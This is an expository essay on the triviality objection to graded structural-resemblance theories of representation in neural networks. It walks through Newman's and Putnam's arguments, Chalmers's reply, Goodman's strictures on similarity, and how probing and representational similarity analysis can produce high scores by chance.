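# The triviality objection to graded structural resemblance as a basis for representation in neural networks

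## What does it mean for a network's states to resemble a domain to some degree?

The triviality objection is an argument in the philosophy of mind that structural resemblance is far too easy to find to explain what makes one thing a representation of another. It concerns views on which a representation shares its structure with the thing it represents, much as the distances on a road map match the distances between real towns. Philosophers developed these views for thoughts and brains. Some now apply them to artificial neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognition, because researchers can record every internal state of a network and calculate how well the states match some domain, such as a set of places or the grammar of a sentence.

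### States, structures and mappings

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Given an input such as a word or a picture, each unit produces a number, its activation, and the numbers across a layer make up an activation pattern. A layer of three units might produce the pattern (0.2, 0.9, 0.1), which can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space. A layer of a thousand units works the same way in a thousand dimensions. The state space of a layer is the set of all the patterns it can take, each a point with one coordinate per unit. States therefore have distances, directions and orderings among them, and inputs that produce similar patterns land close together. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, proposes that language models carry content both in directions in state space and in the distances between activations, which the model's attention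 heads (components that compare the parts of a text with one another) compute.

A structure is a set of items together with relations among them. Four towns form one structure under the relation "at least as far east as" and another under the distances between them. Before comparing structures, someone has to choose which items and relations count. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, makes this point about paper maps. A map contains indefinitely many sets of objects, with indefinitely many relations among them, and nothing in the mathematics favours the ones a traveller cares about. Likewise, one could compare the states of a network layer by straight-line distance, by angle, or by their order along a single unit. *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* attributes much of the trouble resemblance theories have had to this freedom of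 choice.

A mapping pairs a network's internal states with items in a domain. The states structurally resemble the domain if there is a mapping under which relations among the states preserve relations among the items. The strictest kind of resemblance is isomorphism, in which the mapping pairs each state with exactly one item and each item with exactly one state, and every relation in the structure holds between two states exactly when the corresponding relation holds between the matching items.

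Homomorphism is looser than isomorphism because it lets several things on one side map to the same thing on the other. Maley, in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, uses a thermometer to explain why one might want this. Its column moves only in one-centimetre steps from 0 to 100, so it has 101 heights for a continuous range of temperatures, and no one-to-one pairing exists. The many-to-one mapping loses resolution, but a temperature at least as high as another always gets a column at least as tall, and the thermometer plainly works.

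Maley's mapping runs from the temperatures to the heights. Artiga's, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, runs the other way, from the states to the world. He requires a function f such that a relation V holds between two states v₁ and v₂ if and only if a relation H holds between the items f(v₁) and f(v₂). If f is many-to-one, several states can stand for the same item. Mallory originally asked for a version of isomorphism, but conceded to Maley that there was no good reason to rule out this sort of redundancy.

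### What philosophers wanted from resemblance

In 1991, Chris Swoyer wanted to explain how people learn about one thing by studying another, as when a navigator measures a chart and draws a conclusion about the sea. Swoyer called this surrogative reasoning. If the relations in the chart mirror those in the sea, that explains why the conclusion carries over.

Robert Cummins wanted to explain error. In his 1996 theory, which Millikan reviews, a representation equally represents everything it is isomorphic to. Error occurs when a system applies a representation to a target it does not fit. For example, a chess program may need a model of the current board but produce a model of some other position.

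Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie wanted a theory of content suited to brains and neural networks. O'Brien (1998) had already argued that connectionism, which models thinking with such networks, commits its supporters to a resemblance theory of content. O'Brien and Opie (2004), in *Notes towards a structuralist theory of mental representation*, accordingly defined a "second-order" resemblance, in which relations among things in the head match relations among the things they represent. Nothing in the head need be red or round to represent something that is. Their definition requires only a one-to-one pairing of at least some of the objects and some of the relations.

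### Why resemblance had to come in degrees

Isomorphism is all or nothing. If one town on a map is a millimetre out of place, the map's distances are not isomorphic to the distances on the ground, but it is still a map of the same country and probably a good one. A theory that equates representing a target with being isomorphic to it would imply that an inaccurate map is not a map at all. That seems clearly wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) lists the possibility of misrepresentation among the conditions that any account of scientific representation has to meet. For example, J. J. Thomson's model of the atom is inaccurate by current standards, but it is still a model of the atom.

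Cummins's remedy, in the chapter *More about Error*, is to replace correctness with accuracy, which comes in degrees. Accuracy is a relation between a representation and its target, so we don't have to make sense of a sentence being 70 per cent true. Cummins also distinguishes accuracy from usefulness. A field mouse that often mistakes crows for hawks makes many errors, but a quick system with many false alarms may serve the mouse better than a slow, careful one.

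Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, likewise treat structural similarity as a matter of degree, from no similarity to complete structural indistinguishability. They hold that a mechanism relying on an internal map should do better the more closely the map resembles its target. But they add that good maps leave things out and even distort them on purpose, and that a map that copied everything would take too many resources to make and use. Greater resemblance is therefore not always better for a system.

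These are reasons to treat resemblance as a matter of degree, but how to measure that degree is a separate question. Philosophers have mostly spoken only of "more" and "less", while researchers who study networks need a numerical score. Two of their methods are most relevant here.

### Two ways of scoring the match

A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) describes the procedure. A researcher records the network's activations X for a set of inputs, labels each input with a property Y defined independently of the network, and searches for the mapping F from X to Y that predicts best, within some limit on F's complexity. The score is the probe's accuracy, ideally on inputs not used to train it. This is the share of correct answers when the property is a category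 such as noun or verb, and can be the share of variation the predictions explain when it is a quantity such as distance.

Good accuracy suggests that the activations carry information about the property, which later layers could use. Whether it also indicates resemblance depends on the probe. A linear probe for a quantity takes a weighted sum of the activations, which gives each state a position along one direction in the state space. If those positions match the kilometre marks, then the order and spacing of the states along that direction match those of the towns on the road. A more flexible probe can bend and fold the space, so its success may show little more than that different towns produce different states. Ivanova and colleagues argue that when the question is about structure, the form of F is itself the hypothesis, and a finding is more interesting when F is simple.

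Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, needs no trained predictor. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes its basic object, a square table with the same stimuli labeling the rows and columns. Each cell holds the dissimilarity between the activity patterns that two stimuli evoke. The researcher builds a second table for another network, a brain region or a description of the stimuli, and then computes the correlation between the two tables. *Representational geometry* stresses that this is convenient because the method compares distances, so researchers don't have to work out which unit in a network corresponds to which neuron in a brain.

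The comparison still relies on one mapping. Each picture's row in one table is matched with the same picture's row in the other, so the inputs determine which state belongs to which item. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment*, for instance, compares networks' responses to 50 natural images with brain scans of people viewing the same images. It measures dissimilarity for each of the 1,225 distinct pairs of images as one minus the correlation between the two activation patterns, then compares the ranking of the pairs in each layer with the ranking in each brain region.

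Townsend (2023) has already used a measurement of this general kind to evaluate philosophical theories of resemblance, extending an existing method for comparing representations across artificial networks and applying it to the structural accounts of O'Brien and Opie and of the philosopher Paul Churchland.

### Four towns on a road

A small example shows what a score does and does not measure. Four towns, A, B, C and D, lie along a straight road at kilometres 0, 1, 2 and 4. A network has one state for each town, and these states lie on a line in its state space at positions 0, 1, 3 and 4. The four towns form six pairs, as do the four states.

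| Pair | Distance between towns (km) | Distance between states |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 |
| A–C | 2 | 3 |
| A–D | 4 | 4 |
| B–C | 1 | 2 |
| B–D | 3 | 3 |
| C–D | 2 | 1 |

The state for C is too close to the state for D. The distance is off by one for every pair that includes C and correct for the other three pairs.

To get the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, take each distance minus the mean of its column, which is about 2.17 for the towns and 2.33 for the states. Multiplying these deviations pair by pair and adding up gives 5.67. The squared deviations add up to 6.83 for the towns and 7.33 for the states. The correlation is then

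5.67 / √(6.83 × 7.33) ≈ 0.80,

where 1 would mean that the two columns rise and fall together in perfect proportion to their deviations, and 0 that they have no linear relation at all.

These states are isomorphic to the road with respect to the order of the towns, but not the distances between them. There is one state per town, and the states come in the same order as the towns. However, B is as far from A as from C on the road, while the corresponding distances between states are unequal. The states still satisfy O'Brien and Opie's weaker definition even for distance, because the states for A, B and D alone match the road perfectly.

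The degree of resemblance also depends on how it is measured. The best linear probe for these four points multiplies a state's position by 0.9 and subtracts 0.05. It accounts for about 93 per cent of the variation in the kilometre marks, although that figure is inflated because the probe was scored on the same four points used to fit it. This score differs from the correlation of 0.80 because it concerns positions, while the correlation concerns distances between pairs. The correlation doesn't capture everything about distance either, since it stays at 0.80 if the states are stretched out to 0, 10, 30 and 40. So "the degree of resemblance" between a network and a domain is shorthand for a degree relative to a chosen structure, mapping and measure.

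### Three claims about degree

Even if everyone agrees on the 0.80, it is still unclear what that score measures, and the literature is not always clear on this point. Facchin's *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* usefully distinguishes the question of why a state has content at all, and so counts as a representation, from the question of why it represents one target rather than another. How well it represents that target is a further question. A graded account may use resemblance to answer any of these questions, and three claims about degree need to be kept separate.

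The most modest claim, the accuracy claim, is that degree measures how accurate a representation is. On this view, something else, perhaps the states' role in the network, makes them a representation of the road, and 0.80 measures how accurately they represent it. Cummins's remarks on accuracy fit this view, as does Facchin's observation that a map is a better representation the better it resembles its target.

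On a threshold view, states must resemble a domain to some minimum degree to represent it at all. The four states represent the road if the threshold is 0.7 but not if it is 0.9, so anyone who holds this view needs a reason for choosing a particular threshold. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe a component as "sufficiently" similar to its target, but they mean similar enough for the mechanism to succeed at its task, which is a different requirement.

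One can also drop the threshold and make the graded-status claim, which is that being a representation is itself a matter of degree, as being tall is. States that score 0.80 are then more of a representation of the road than states that score 0.30, and representation need not begin at any particular score. This claim is easy to confuse with the accuracy claim because both attach the same number to the same states, but a portrait can be less accurate without obviously being less of a portrait.

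The triviality objection, which descends from arguments by Max Newman and Hilary Putnam, is that almost any rich enough set of states resembles almost any domain to some degree if one can freely choose the relations and the mapping. If so, resemblance cannot distinguish the states that represent a domain from those that do not.

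## How do Newman and Putnam argue that structure alone is easy to come by?

The mathematician Max Newman criticised a theory of how people know the physical world, and the philosopher Hilary Putnam criticised the idea that a mind is a kind of program. Each showed that a structure that was supposed to be special can be found almost anywhere.

### Newman's argument against Russell

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that we can know the structure of the things we do not perceive, but not their qualities. A listener who hears notes of different pitches can infer that the causes of those experiences also differ and form a series corresponding to the series of pitches, but cannot tell what the causes are like in themselves. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, likened this knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description.

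Newman found the theory attractive, but argued that it left us with almost nothing to know. By "the same structure" he meant isomorphism. For example, a group of people has the same structure as a diagram with a dot for each person and a line joining the dots of every two people who know each other.

Russell's claim about the unperceived world then amounts to saying that there is some relation R under which the world has a certain structure W. Newman pointed out that this is true of any collection with the right number of members.

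The four towns on the road show why. We can take any four activation patterns, w, x, y and z, whether from a chess-playing network or a random number generator, and pair town A with w, B with x, C with y and D with z. We then define relations between the patterns to match the distances between the towns. Towns A and B are one kilometre apart, and so are B and C, so we define "one step apart" as the relation that holds only between w and x and between x and y. "Two steps apart" holds only between w and y and between y and z, because A and C are two kilometres apart and so are C and D. In the same way, "three steps apart" holds only between x and z, and "four steps apart" only between w and z. Under these relations, the patterns are isomorphic to the road.

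Any pairing of the towns with the patterns works. Town A can go with any of the four patterns, B with any of the remaining three and C with either of the last two, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 pairings. If A goes with z, B with w, C with y and D with x, then "one step apart" holds between z and w and between w and y instead, and the match is still perfect. The same four patterns therefore have the structure of the road in 24 different ways. They also have the structure of four composers in order of birth, or of any other domain with four items.

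Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, gives the general proof. Let a structure S consist of a set U with relations R₁, …, Rₖ, and let V be any set with at least as many members as U. Then some function r sends each member of U to a different member of V. For each relation Rᵢ on U, define a relation Rᵢ′ on V as its image:

Rᵢ′ = {(r(a₁), …, r(aₙ)) : (a₁, …, aₙ) ∈ Rᵢ}.

Members of U stand in Rᵢ exactly when their partners in V stand in Rᵢ′, as isomorphism requires. If r leaves some members of V without partners, those members stand in none of the new relations, and the part of V that r maps U onto is isomorphic to S.

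Only the number of things is left to discover. A layer needs at least four possible states to match four towns one to one. Networks easily meet this kind of condition, because a layer whose activations vary continuously has more states than any finite domain has items. If a layer represented the road whenever *some* relation on its states had the road's structure, every such layer would represent the road, along with every other finite domain.

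### Does any set of pairs count as a relation?

The proof assumes that any set of pairs counts as a relation. (For relations among three or more things, any set of sequences of the right length counts.) The relation "one step apart" was just a list of two pairs of patterns. Russell could not consistently object to it, because his own definition of a relation allowed such lists.

One could still object that a relation of this kind is fictitious. Newman defined a fictitious relation as one whose only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and he argued that excluding such relations doesn't help. Suppose we know enough about four events to name them a, α, β and γ, and we want a relation that joins a to each of the others and holds nowhere else. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" holds between exactly those pairs, and it is more than a list of them.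 A researcher could similarly save activation patterns in numbered files and use the relation "saved in consecutive files", which is silly but not fictitious in Newman's sense.

The defender therefore has to require that the relation be *important*. Newman replied that Russell had no way of comparing the importance of relations when all that is known about them is which things they connect. Importance would have to be a basic quality of the world that could not be analysed further, which Newman thought absurd.

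Newman did not conclude that all talk of structure is empty. He held that a statement about structure is informative when it concerns a given, definite relation. Take the earlier states at positions 0, 1, 3 and 4, and fix the relation as straight-line distance. Now none of the 24 pairings gives an isomorphism, because two pairs of towns are two apart and only one pair of states is. (Fixing the relation does not always achieve so much. Any four distinct positions on a line match the order of the towns under one of the 24 pairings, so a match in order means little until someone fixes the pairing too.)

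This remedy conflicts with Russell's claim that we can know only the structure of the unperceived world, because anyone who can name the relation that gives that world its structure knows something else about it. Votsis therefore presents Newman's challenge as a dilemma in which Russell's theory is either trivial or false. Russell conceded in a letter to Newman that he had been wrong to say we can know only structure, and he gave up the pure form of the theory.

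A researcher who studies a network is in a better position than Russell was, because they can record every activation and specify straight-line distance as the relation. But the same states stand in many definite relations, and different relations match different domains. Someone who thinks that resemblance makes the states represent the road still has to explain why a match under straight-line distance counts and a match under the other relations does not.

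### Putnam's rock

In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam criticized computational functionalism, the view that having a mind consists in running the right program. He argued that every ordinary physical system runs every program of a certain simple kind, so a rock would have a mind if running such a program were enough for having one.

The programs are finite automata, each of which has a finite list of states and a rule that fixes which state comes next. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the test Putnam seems to have had in mind for whether a physical system realises one. There must be a mapping from the system's physical states to the automaton's states such that, whenever the system is in one physical state, this causes it to move into another that maps to the state the rule prescribes. This is a kind of structural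 resemblance in which the relation is causal succession.

Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and we observe a rock for four minutes. Let p₁ be the range of exact physical conditions the rock passes through in the first minute, p₂ the range for the second, and so on up to p₄. If we define A as "p₁ or p₃" and B as "p₂ or p₄", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the automaton requires. Putnam's own example ran for seven minutes.

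A different grouping gives a different automaton. If the rule is that A leads to B, B leads to C, and C leads back to itself, the rock follows it when A is p₁, B is p₂, and C is "p₃ or p₄". The only physical assumption is that the rock never returns to exactly the same total condition. Otherwise, a single condition might have to count as A at one time and C at another. Putnam defended this assumption by arguing that every ordinary system is open to radiation from some natural clock. Chalmers accepts it for the sake of argument.

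Putnam argued that any system with the right input-output behaviour realises every automaton with that behaviour. He did not claim that a rock realises such automata, since it may not have the right inputs and outputs. Chalmers illustrates the argument with two programs. One outputs zero whatever number it receives, and the other checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero anyway. Putnam's argument implies that any system running the first is also running the second, though most simple systems running the first would seem not to be. On this argument, functionalism collapses into behaviourism, the view that only the behaviour matters.

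### What does Chalmers's reply block?

Chalmers objects that Putnam has matched only one run of the automaton. The rock may have gone from p₁ to p₂ that day, but if someone had kicked it at 12:01, it might have ended up in a condition that was neither A nor B. In a real implementation, A reliably leads to B, however the system got into A. The mapping must also cover states that the automaton never enters during that run. If C and D also alternate under the rule, some physical states must count as C and D, and the first *would* have to lead to the second, but Putnam's construction provides no such states.

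Chalmers then shows that a system needs only a clock and a dial to meet these demands. A clock is a part that reliably runs through a series of states, and a dial is a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Suppose we label the clock's successive ticks A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and C, D, C, D when it is at 2. Each transition is then reliable, and if the dial had been at 2, the system would have gone from C to D. Chalmers extends this construction to prove that every system with a clock and a dial implements every finite automaton that takes no input.

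Adding inputs helps less than one would hope. If a system also records everything it receives, each sequence of inputs leaves it in a different state, and one can group those states to fit any automaton with the right input-output behaviour. A device that always outputs zero, with a dial and an input memory, implements the prime-checking program. Chalmers admits this is counterintuitive, and takes it as a sign that such automata are too simple to describe a mind.

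His remedy is to require separate parts. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of components, and a rule determines each component from the components of the previous state. A physical system implements the automaton only if each component corresponds to a distinct region of the system and every combination of component values would lead to the right transition.

This rules out the rock, because to fake such an automaton, each region would have to carry a record of what every other region had been doing. With three components, the record triples in length at each step, so after a hundred steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer. No realistic system has room for that. Chalmers thinks that even an impossibly large system that did should not count as an implementation, but he leaves open what further condition would exclude it.

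Chalmers requires the components of an automaton to occupy separate regions of the system. He shows that if a component could be any grouping of the system's total states, an automaton with parts would be as easy to implement as one without, and Putnam's trick would work again. This rule is hard to apply to neural networks because, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, trained networks tend to spread information over many units in overlapping ways. In one network that compared pairs of objects, an earlier experiment found the expected algorithm only after rotating the axes of a layer's state space, so the algorithm's variables did not correspond to separate groups of units. Chalmers suspected that requiring separate regions might be too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves its data around. But some restriction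 is still needed, because a theorem from 2025 shows that any network can be matched to any algorithm if there are no limits on how the network is re-described.

Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems*, argues that causal conditions like Chalmers's exclude clear cases of computation. When a person works through a program with pencil and paper, one line of symbols does not cause the next, yet the person is carrying out the program. Schweizer concludes that describing something as a computer is a convention, which is useful for a laptop but of little use for a stone. The example seems weaker than he suggests, because the person would have written something different if the page had shown a different symbol. Chalmers counts that kind of dependence as causal structure, even when it runs through a human being.

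In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop gives up Putnam's full conclusion and defends the narrower claim that, over a finite period, any open system realises the series of states an automaton actually passes through. Chalmers could accept this, since he objected that a single series of states is not the whole automaton. They still disagree about whether transitions that never happen could matter to a mind, a question that has no obvious counterpart for maps and roads.

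Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, raises a problem that carries over more directly. Even under Chalmers's conditions, a single system may implement several complex automata at once. Chalmers accepts this but denies that it makes implementation trivial, because most systems still fail to implement any given complex automaton. He seems right. But a theory of representation usually has to both exclude most candidates and explain why a state is about one domain when it matches several.

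### What the two arguments have in common

Putnam's argument is close to Newman's. John Searle made a claim similar to Putnam's, that the molecules in his wall could be interpreted as running the word processor WordStar. Schweizer reports that B. Jack Copeland supplied a proof of Searle's claim and regarded it as essentially Newman's objection in different notation.

Both arguments rely on grouping things arbitrarily. Newman groups pairs of things into a relation, and Putnam groups physical conditions into a state such as "p₁ or p₃". Both also rely on a free choice of mapping, so nothing about a pattern or a minute of a rock's existence determines which item it must be mapped to.

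However, the two arguments hold different things fixed. Newman starts with definite objects and makes up the relations, while Putnam starts with a definite relation, causal succession, and makes up the states. A theory of resemblance therefore has to limit the states and the mapping as well as the relation. Suppose everyone agrees to compare states by straight-line distance, but a theorist may count any scattered collection of activation patterns as "the state for town C" and choose whichever member is convenient for each comparison. The theorist then regains much of the freedom that fixing the relation removed.

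Newman's argument is also stronger than Putnam's, because it is a theorem of set theory that must be accepted if its premise about relations is granted. Putnam's argument relies on assumptions about physics and causation, and Chalmers replies to it by setting a stricter causal requirement. That reply does not work against Newman's argument as it stands, because two structures can resemble each other without any causal process. Replies to Newman have therefore had to dispute the premise or question the theorem's significance.

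### Can we limit which relations count?

Rudolf Carnap met the same problem in *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), published in the same year as Newman's paper. He tried to define the concepts of science from a single basic relation among experiences, and then to describe even that relation by its structure alone. He saw that if any set of pairs counted as a relation, other relations with the same structure would also fit the description. He therefore restricted the theory to what he called founded relations, which correspond to something that people can experience and that is in some sense natural, and he suggested treating foundedness as a basic concept of logic. The usual objection is that which relations people can experience is not a matter of logic. Foundedness may well exclude the unwanted relations, but it adds something besides structure, as Newman said a defender of structure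 would have to do.

David Lewis made a similar restriction part of a general metaphysics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, Lewis accepted Newman's premise that any set of ordered pairs yields a relation, but held that only some of these relations are natural, and some perfectly so. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis applied the idea to a different argument of Putnam's, about how words get their reference. If a general term can refer to any class of things, it is hard to say what makes one interpretation of a language correct. Lewis answered that natural classes are better candidates for reference than arbitrary ones. Van Fraassen, in his own paper called *Putnam's Paradox*, describes this as a commitment to a real division between natural and arbitrary classes that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of them.

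The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* describes a sceptical view on which people who rank properties as more or less natural are mistaking their own interests and purposes for a feature of the world. For a related reason, Chalmers declined to rely on the objection that "p₁ or p₃" is an unnatural state of the rock. He saw no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support it.

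Lewis's distinction is hard to apply to a network, even for someone who accepts it. The perfectly natural relations are usually taken to be those of fundamental physics, and straight-line distance between activation patterns is far from fundamental. The activations are numbers in a computer's memory, and two patterns can be close together in the state space while the hardware stores them far apart. Straight-line distance might still be more natural than "saved in consecutive files", but it's much less clear that it is more natural than angle, or than the order of the states along a single unit.

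There may also be too many respectable relations. Newman anticipated this when he said that, even with a good way of classifying relations, we would still need evidence that the respectable ones do not produce every structure. Consider a layer of a thousand units, each of which orders the states for the four towns by activation. Higher activation on a given unit is about as simple as a relation in a network can be. There are 24 possible orders, so if the units ordered the states at random, about 42 of them would put the towns in the right order from west to east. The problem shrinks quickly as the domain grows. Ten towns have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so a chance match in a thousand units is very unlikely. A restriction to simple relations therefore protects claims about large domains much better than claims about small ones.

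### Is structural knowledge informative anyway?

Votsis questions whether Newman's theorem makes structural knowledge trivial. He concedes that it is uninformative to say only that some relation with a certain structure exists, but he thinks a defender of Russell says more. On this view, scientists discover relations among things they can observe, work out the structure of those relations, and infer that the unobserved causes have the same structure.

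He compares this to counting. We know from arithmetic, without any observation, that 133 and 123 make 256. But someone who has two piles of objects and counts 256 in total has still learned something about those objects, and could have made a mistake. Similarly, set theory lets us impose any structure we like on a large enough collection without singling one out, whereas we pick out particular structures by observation.

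The standard rejoinder comes from William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman, whose 1985 paper revived interest in Newman's argument. They agree that our knowledge of structure is not trivial, since we do not simply stipulate that the world has the structures our theories describe. They infer that this knowledge cannot be *purely* structural. Observation and structure together are still not enough to identify which relation a theory is about, because there is always another relation with the same structure. Votsis accepts this and argues, drawing on W. V. O. Quine, that we should stop expecting to single out one relation. Quine held that we can interpret a theory only by relying on a background theory, which needs interpreting in turn.

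Votsis's analogy shows that a discovery can be informative even when mathematics guarantees that some match exists. But the person who counts 256 objects is counting particular piles, just as the scientist starts from particular observed relations. Newman called statements about structure trivial only when they leave the relation unspecified, and Votsis agrees with him about those.

The defence also helps a theory of representation less than it helps a theory of knowledge. The correlation of 0.80 between the towns and the four states is informative in Votsis's sense, since someone had to measure it and it could have been lower. But it does not establish that the states represent the road, because they may match many other domains equally well. Votsis accepts that a structure can have several interpretations, but this is harder to accept when the question is what a state is about.

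## Does the argument still work when resemblance comes in degrees?

Newman and Putnam both attacked yes-or-no claims, so a defender of a graded account can accept their arguments and still hope to avoid the conclusion. Every layer may resemble the road a little, but if the layers of a navigation network score 0.9 and those of a chess network score 0.1, that difference might be enough for a theory of representation.

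Whether such differences exist depends on how freely researchers may match states to items, so the objection comes in three versions. The unrestricted version allows any mapping and any relation. In the fitted version, researchers search for the best mapping of some limited kind, for example by training a linear probe. In the fixed version, they choose the mapping before calculating any score, as in representational similarity analysis, where the inputs determine which state matches which item.

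### When any mapping and any relation will do

Newman's construction raises the four states' score against the road from 0.80 to 1, because it replaces straight-line distance with an invented "distance" that matches the road exactly. If the degree of resemblance is the best score that any mapping and relation can achieve, then every layer with enough states resembles every finite domain perfectly, and raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 excludes none of these cases.

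Requiring straight-line distance doesn't prevent a trivial match if the theorist can still choose which states stand for the towns. A layer whose activations vary continuously has states spaced like the towns, at 0, 1, 2 and 4 along some direction, perhaps after a change of scale, and these match the road exactly. If a layer of a thousand units can take every pattern in some small region of its state space, that region contains a scaled copy of any 1,001 points with straight-line distances between them.

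Looking only at the best score may seem unfair, because two things can be alike in some respects and unlike in others. Their degree of resemblance could instead be the proportion of respects in which they are alike. Nelson Goodman's "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970; published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, 2020) makes the classic case against this idea. If sharing one property is enough to make two things similar, everything is similar to everything else, but if they must share all their properties, no two things are similar. The remaining option is that two things are more alike the more properties they share.

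Goodman treated a property as a class of things and showed that every pair of things then shares the same number of properties. In a universe of three objects, any two share two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. In a universe of n objects, a class that contains both a and b can include or leave out each of the other n − 2 objects, so any two objects share 2ⁿ⁻² classes. Quine (1969) likewise observed that any two things are both members of any number of sets, so similarity cannot be a matter of counting shared properties until we settle what counts as a property.

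Satosi Watanabe had reached the same number in 1969 by counting predicates, a result often called the ugly duckling theorem. *Pictures and Properties*, a chapter on realism in pictures, sets out the reasoning. The simple predicates "is red" and "is square" sort things into four kinds: red squares, other red things, other squares, and everything else. A compound predicate such as "is red or not square" applies to some selection of these kinds, so there are 2⁴ = 16 predicates in all. Any two things of different kinds both satisfy four of these predicates, or 2ⁿ⁻² when there are n kinds. If every predicate counts equally, a duckling has as much in common with a swan as one swan has with another.

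The chapter then works out the degree of resemblance as a proportion. Each thing satisfies 2ⁿ⁻¹ predicates, so the number that at least one of the two satisfies is

2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2ⁿ⁻² = 3 × 2ⁿ⁻².

Suppose there are n things and every set of them counts as a property. Any two things then share 2ⁿ⁻² properties, which is exactly one third of the properties that at least one of them has. By this measure, the *Mona Lisa* resembles its sitter no more than *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* resembles the women of Avignon.

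These results are about single objects, but similar counting works for structures. The four towns form 16 ordered pairs, counting each town paired with itself, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations among them, and as many among the four states. Under each of the 24 pairings of towns with states, every relation among the towns has exactly one counterpart among the states, so no pairing preserves more relations than any other. The best score is always 1 and the proportion is always the same, so degrees add nothing to Newman's argument in the unrestricted version.

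The obvious reply is that some properties matter more than others. *Pictures and Properties* proposes dividing the total weight of the shared properties by the total weight of all the properties that either thing has, though it leaves open whether the weights reflect people's interests or how natural the properties are. Goodman had considered weights and thought they shifted too easily to support a fixed distinction. At an airport, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owner about its destination. This shifting is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants representation to be a fact about the network alone, but less so for a researcher who only has to report which weights they chose.

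Goodman also argued that once we name the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" becomes superfluous. To say that two bags are similar in having a certain weight is just to say that both have that weight. This argument doesn't fully apply to structural scores, because someone who has chosen straight-line distance still has to calculate the 0.80. But Goodman seems right that calling the result "resemblance" adds nothing to it.

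### When the researcher fits the mapping

Researchers restrict which mappings they allow. With a linear probe, a perfect score is no longer guaranteed, but the baseline score for a meaningless property can be surprisingly high.

Suppose a probe sorts the four towns into two classes by placing a cut-off along the line of states. There are 16 ways to label four towns "yes" or "no", and a cut-off can reproduce 8 of them. For instance, it can separate A and B from C and D, but not A and C from B and D.

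The general count goes by the name of Thomas Cover, who published it in a well-known paper of 1965 and in an earlier report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964). Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Let C(p, N) be the number of ways to label p points in N dimensions so that a flat boundary through the origin separates the two classes. Now add one more point. Every labelling that worked before still works with at least one label for the new point. It works with both labels if some successful boundary can pass through the new point, since a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(p, N − 1) labellings have this property. Hence

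C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1),

and repeating the step gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)].

The constant that a linear probe adds to its weighted sum acts like the weight on an extra activation that always equals 1, so a probe on d activations has N = d + 1. For the four states on a line, d = 1 and N = 2, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8, which is the correct count.

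When p is no larger than N, the bracket includes every binomial coefficient in its row. These add up to 2ᵖ⁻¹, so all 2ᵖ labellings work. When p = 2N, the bracket includes exactly the first half of a symmetrical row, so half of all labellings work. A linear probe on d dimensions can therefore fit any two-way labelling of d + 1 points and half of all labellings of 2(d + 1) points. For a layer of 4,096 units, a researcher could label 4,097 inputs by tossing a coin, and some linear probe would get every label right. With 8,194 inputs, the chance that such a probe exists would be one half. The chance then falls fairly sharply, and with 5 per cent more inputs it is about five in a million.

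The count assumes that the points are in general position, which here means that no set of d + 1 or fewer points is linearly dependent once each point is extended by the constant 1. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) point out in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* that this assumption usually fails when data concentrate on a low-dimensional structure. They split such data into components and show that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans, rather than twice the number of dimensions available. If the activations for a set of sentences lie in a 100-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-unit layer, a probe can fit random labels for about 200 of them rather than thousands, so 8,194 is best read as an upper limit. A little noise in the other directions technically restores general position, but a probe then needs very large weights to use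 that noise.

Quantities raise the same difficulty as labels. Suppose a researcher records 50 activations for each of 101 items and uses linear regression to predict a random number assigned to each item. The expected R², the share of variation that the fit accounts for, is 0.5.

The 101 target numbers form a vector in a 101-dimensional space. Subtracting their mean leaves 100 dimensions, of which the 50 features span 50. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) express the R² of a regression as the share of the target's squared length that lies in the space the predictors span. If the target is normally distributed noise, its vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so on average each dimension gets a hundredth of the squared length and the 50 dimensions together get half. In general, the expected R² is the number of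 features divided by one less than the number of items. In this example, the R² would be between 0.36 and 0.64 about 95 per cent of the time, so a researcher who expected noise to score near zero would be badly misled.

The probe for the road had one feature and four items, so noise would score 33 per cent on average. The probe's 93 per cent therefore looks less impressive than it would if noise scored zero.

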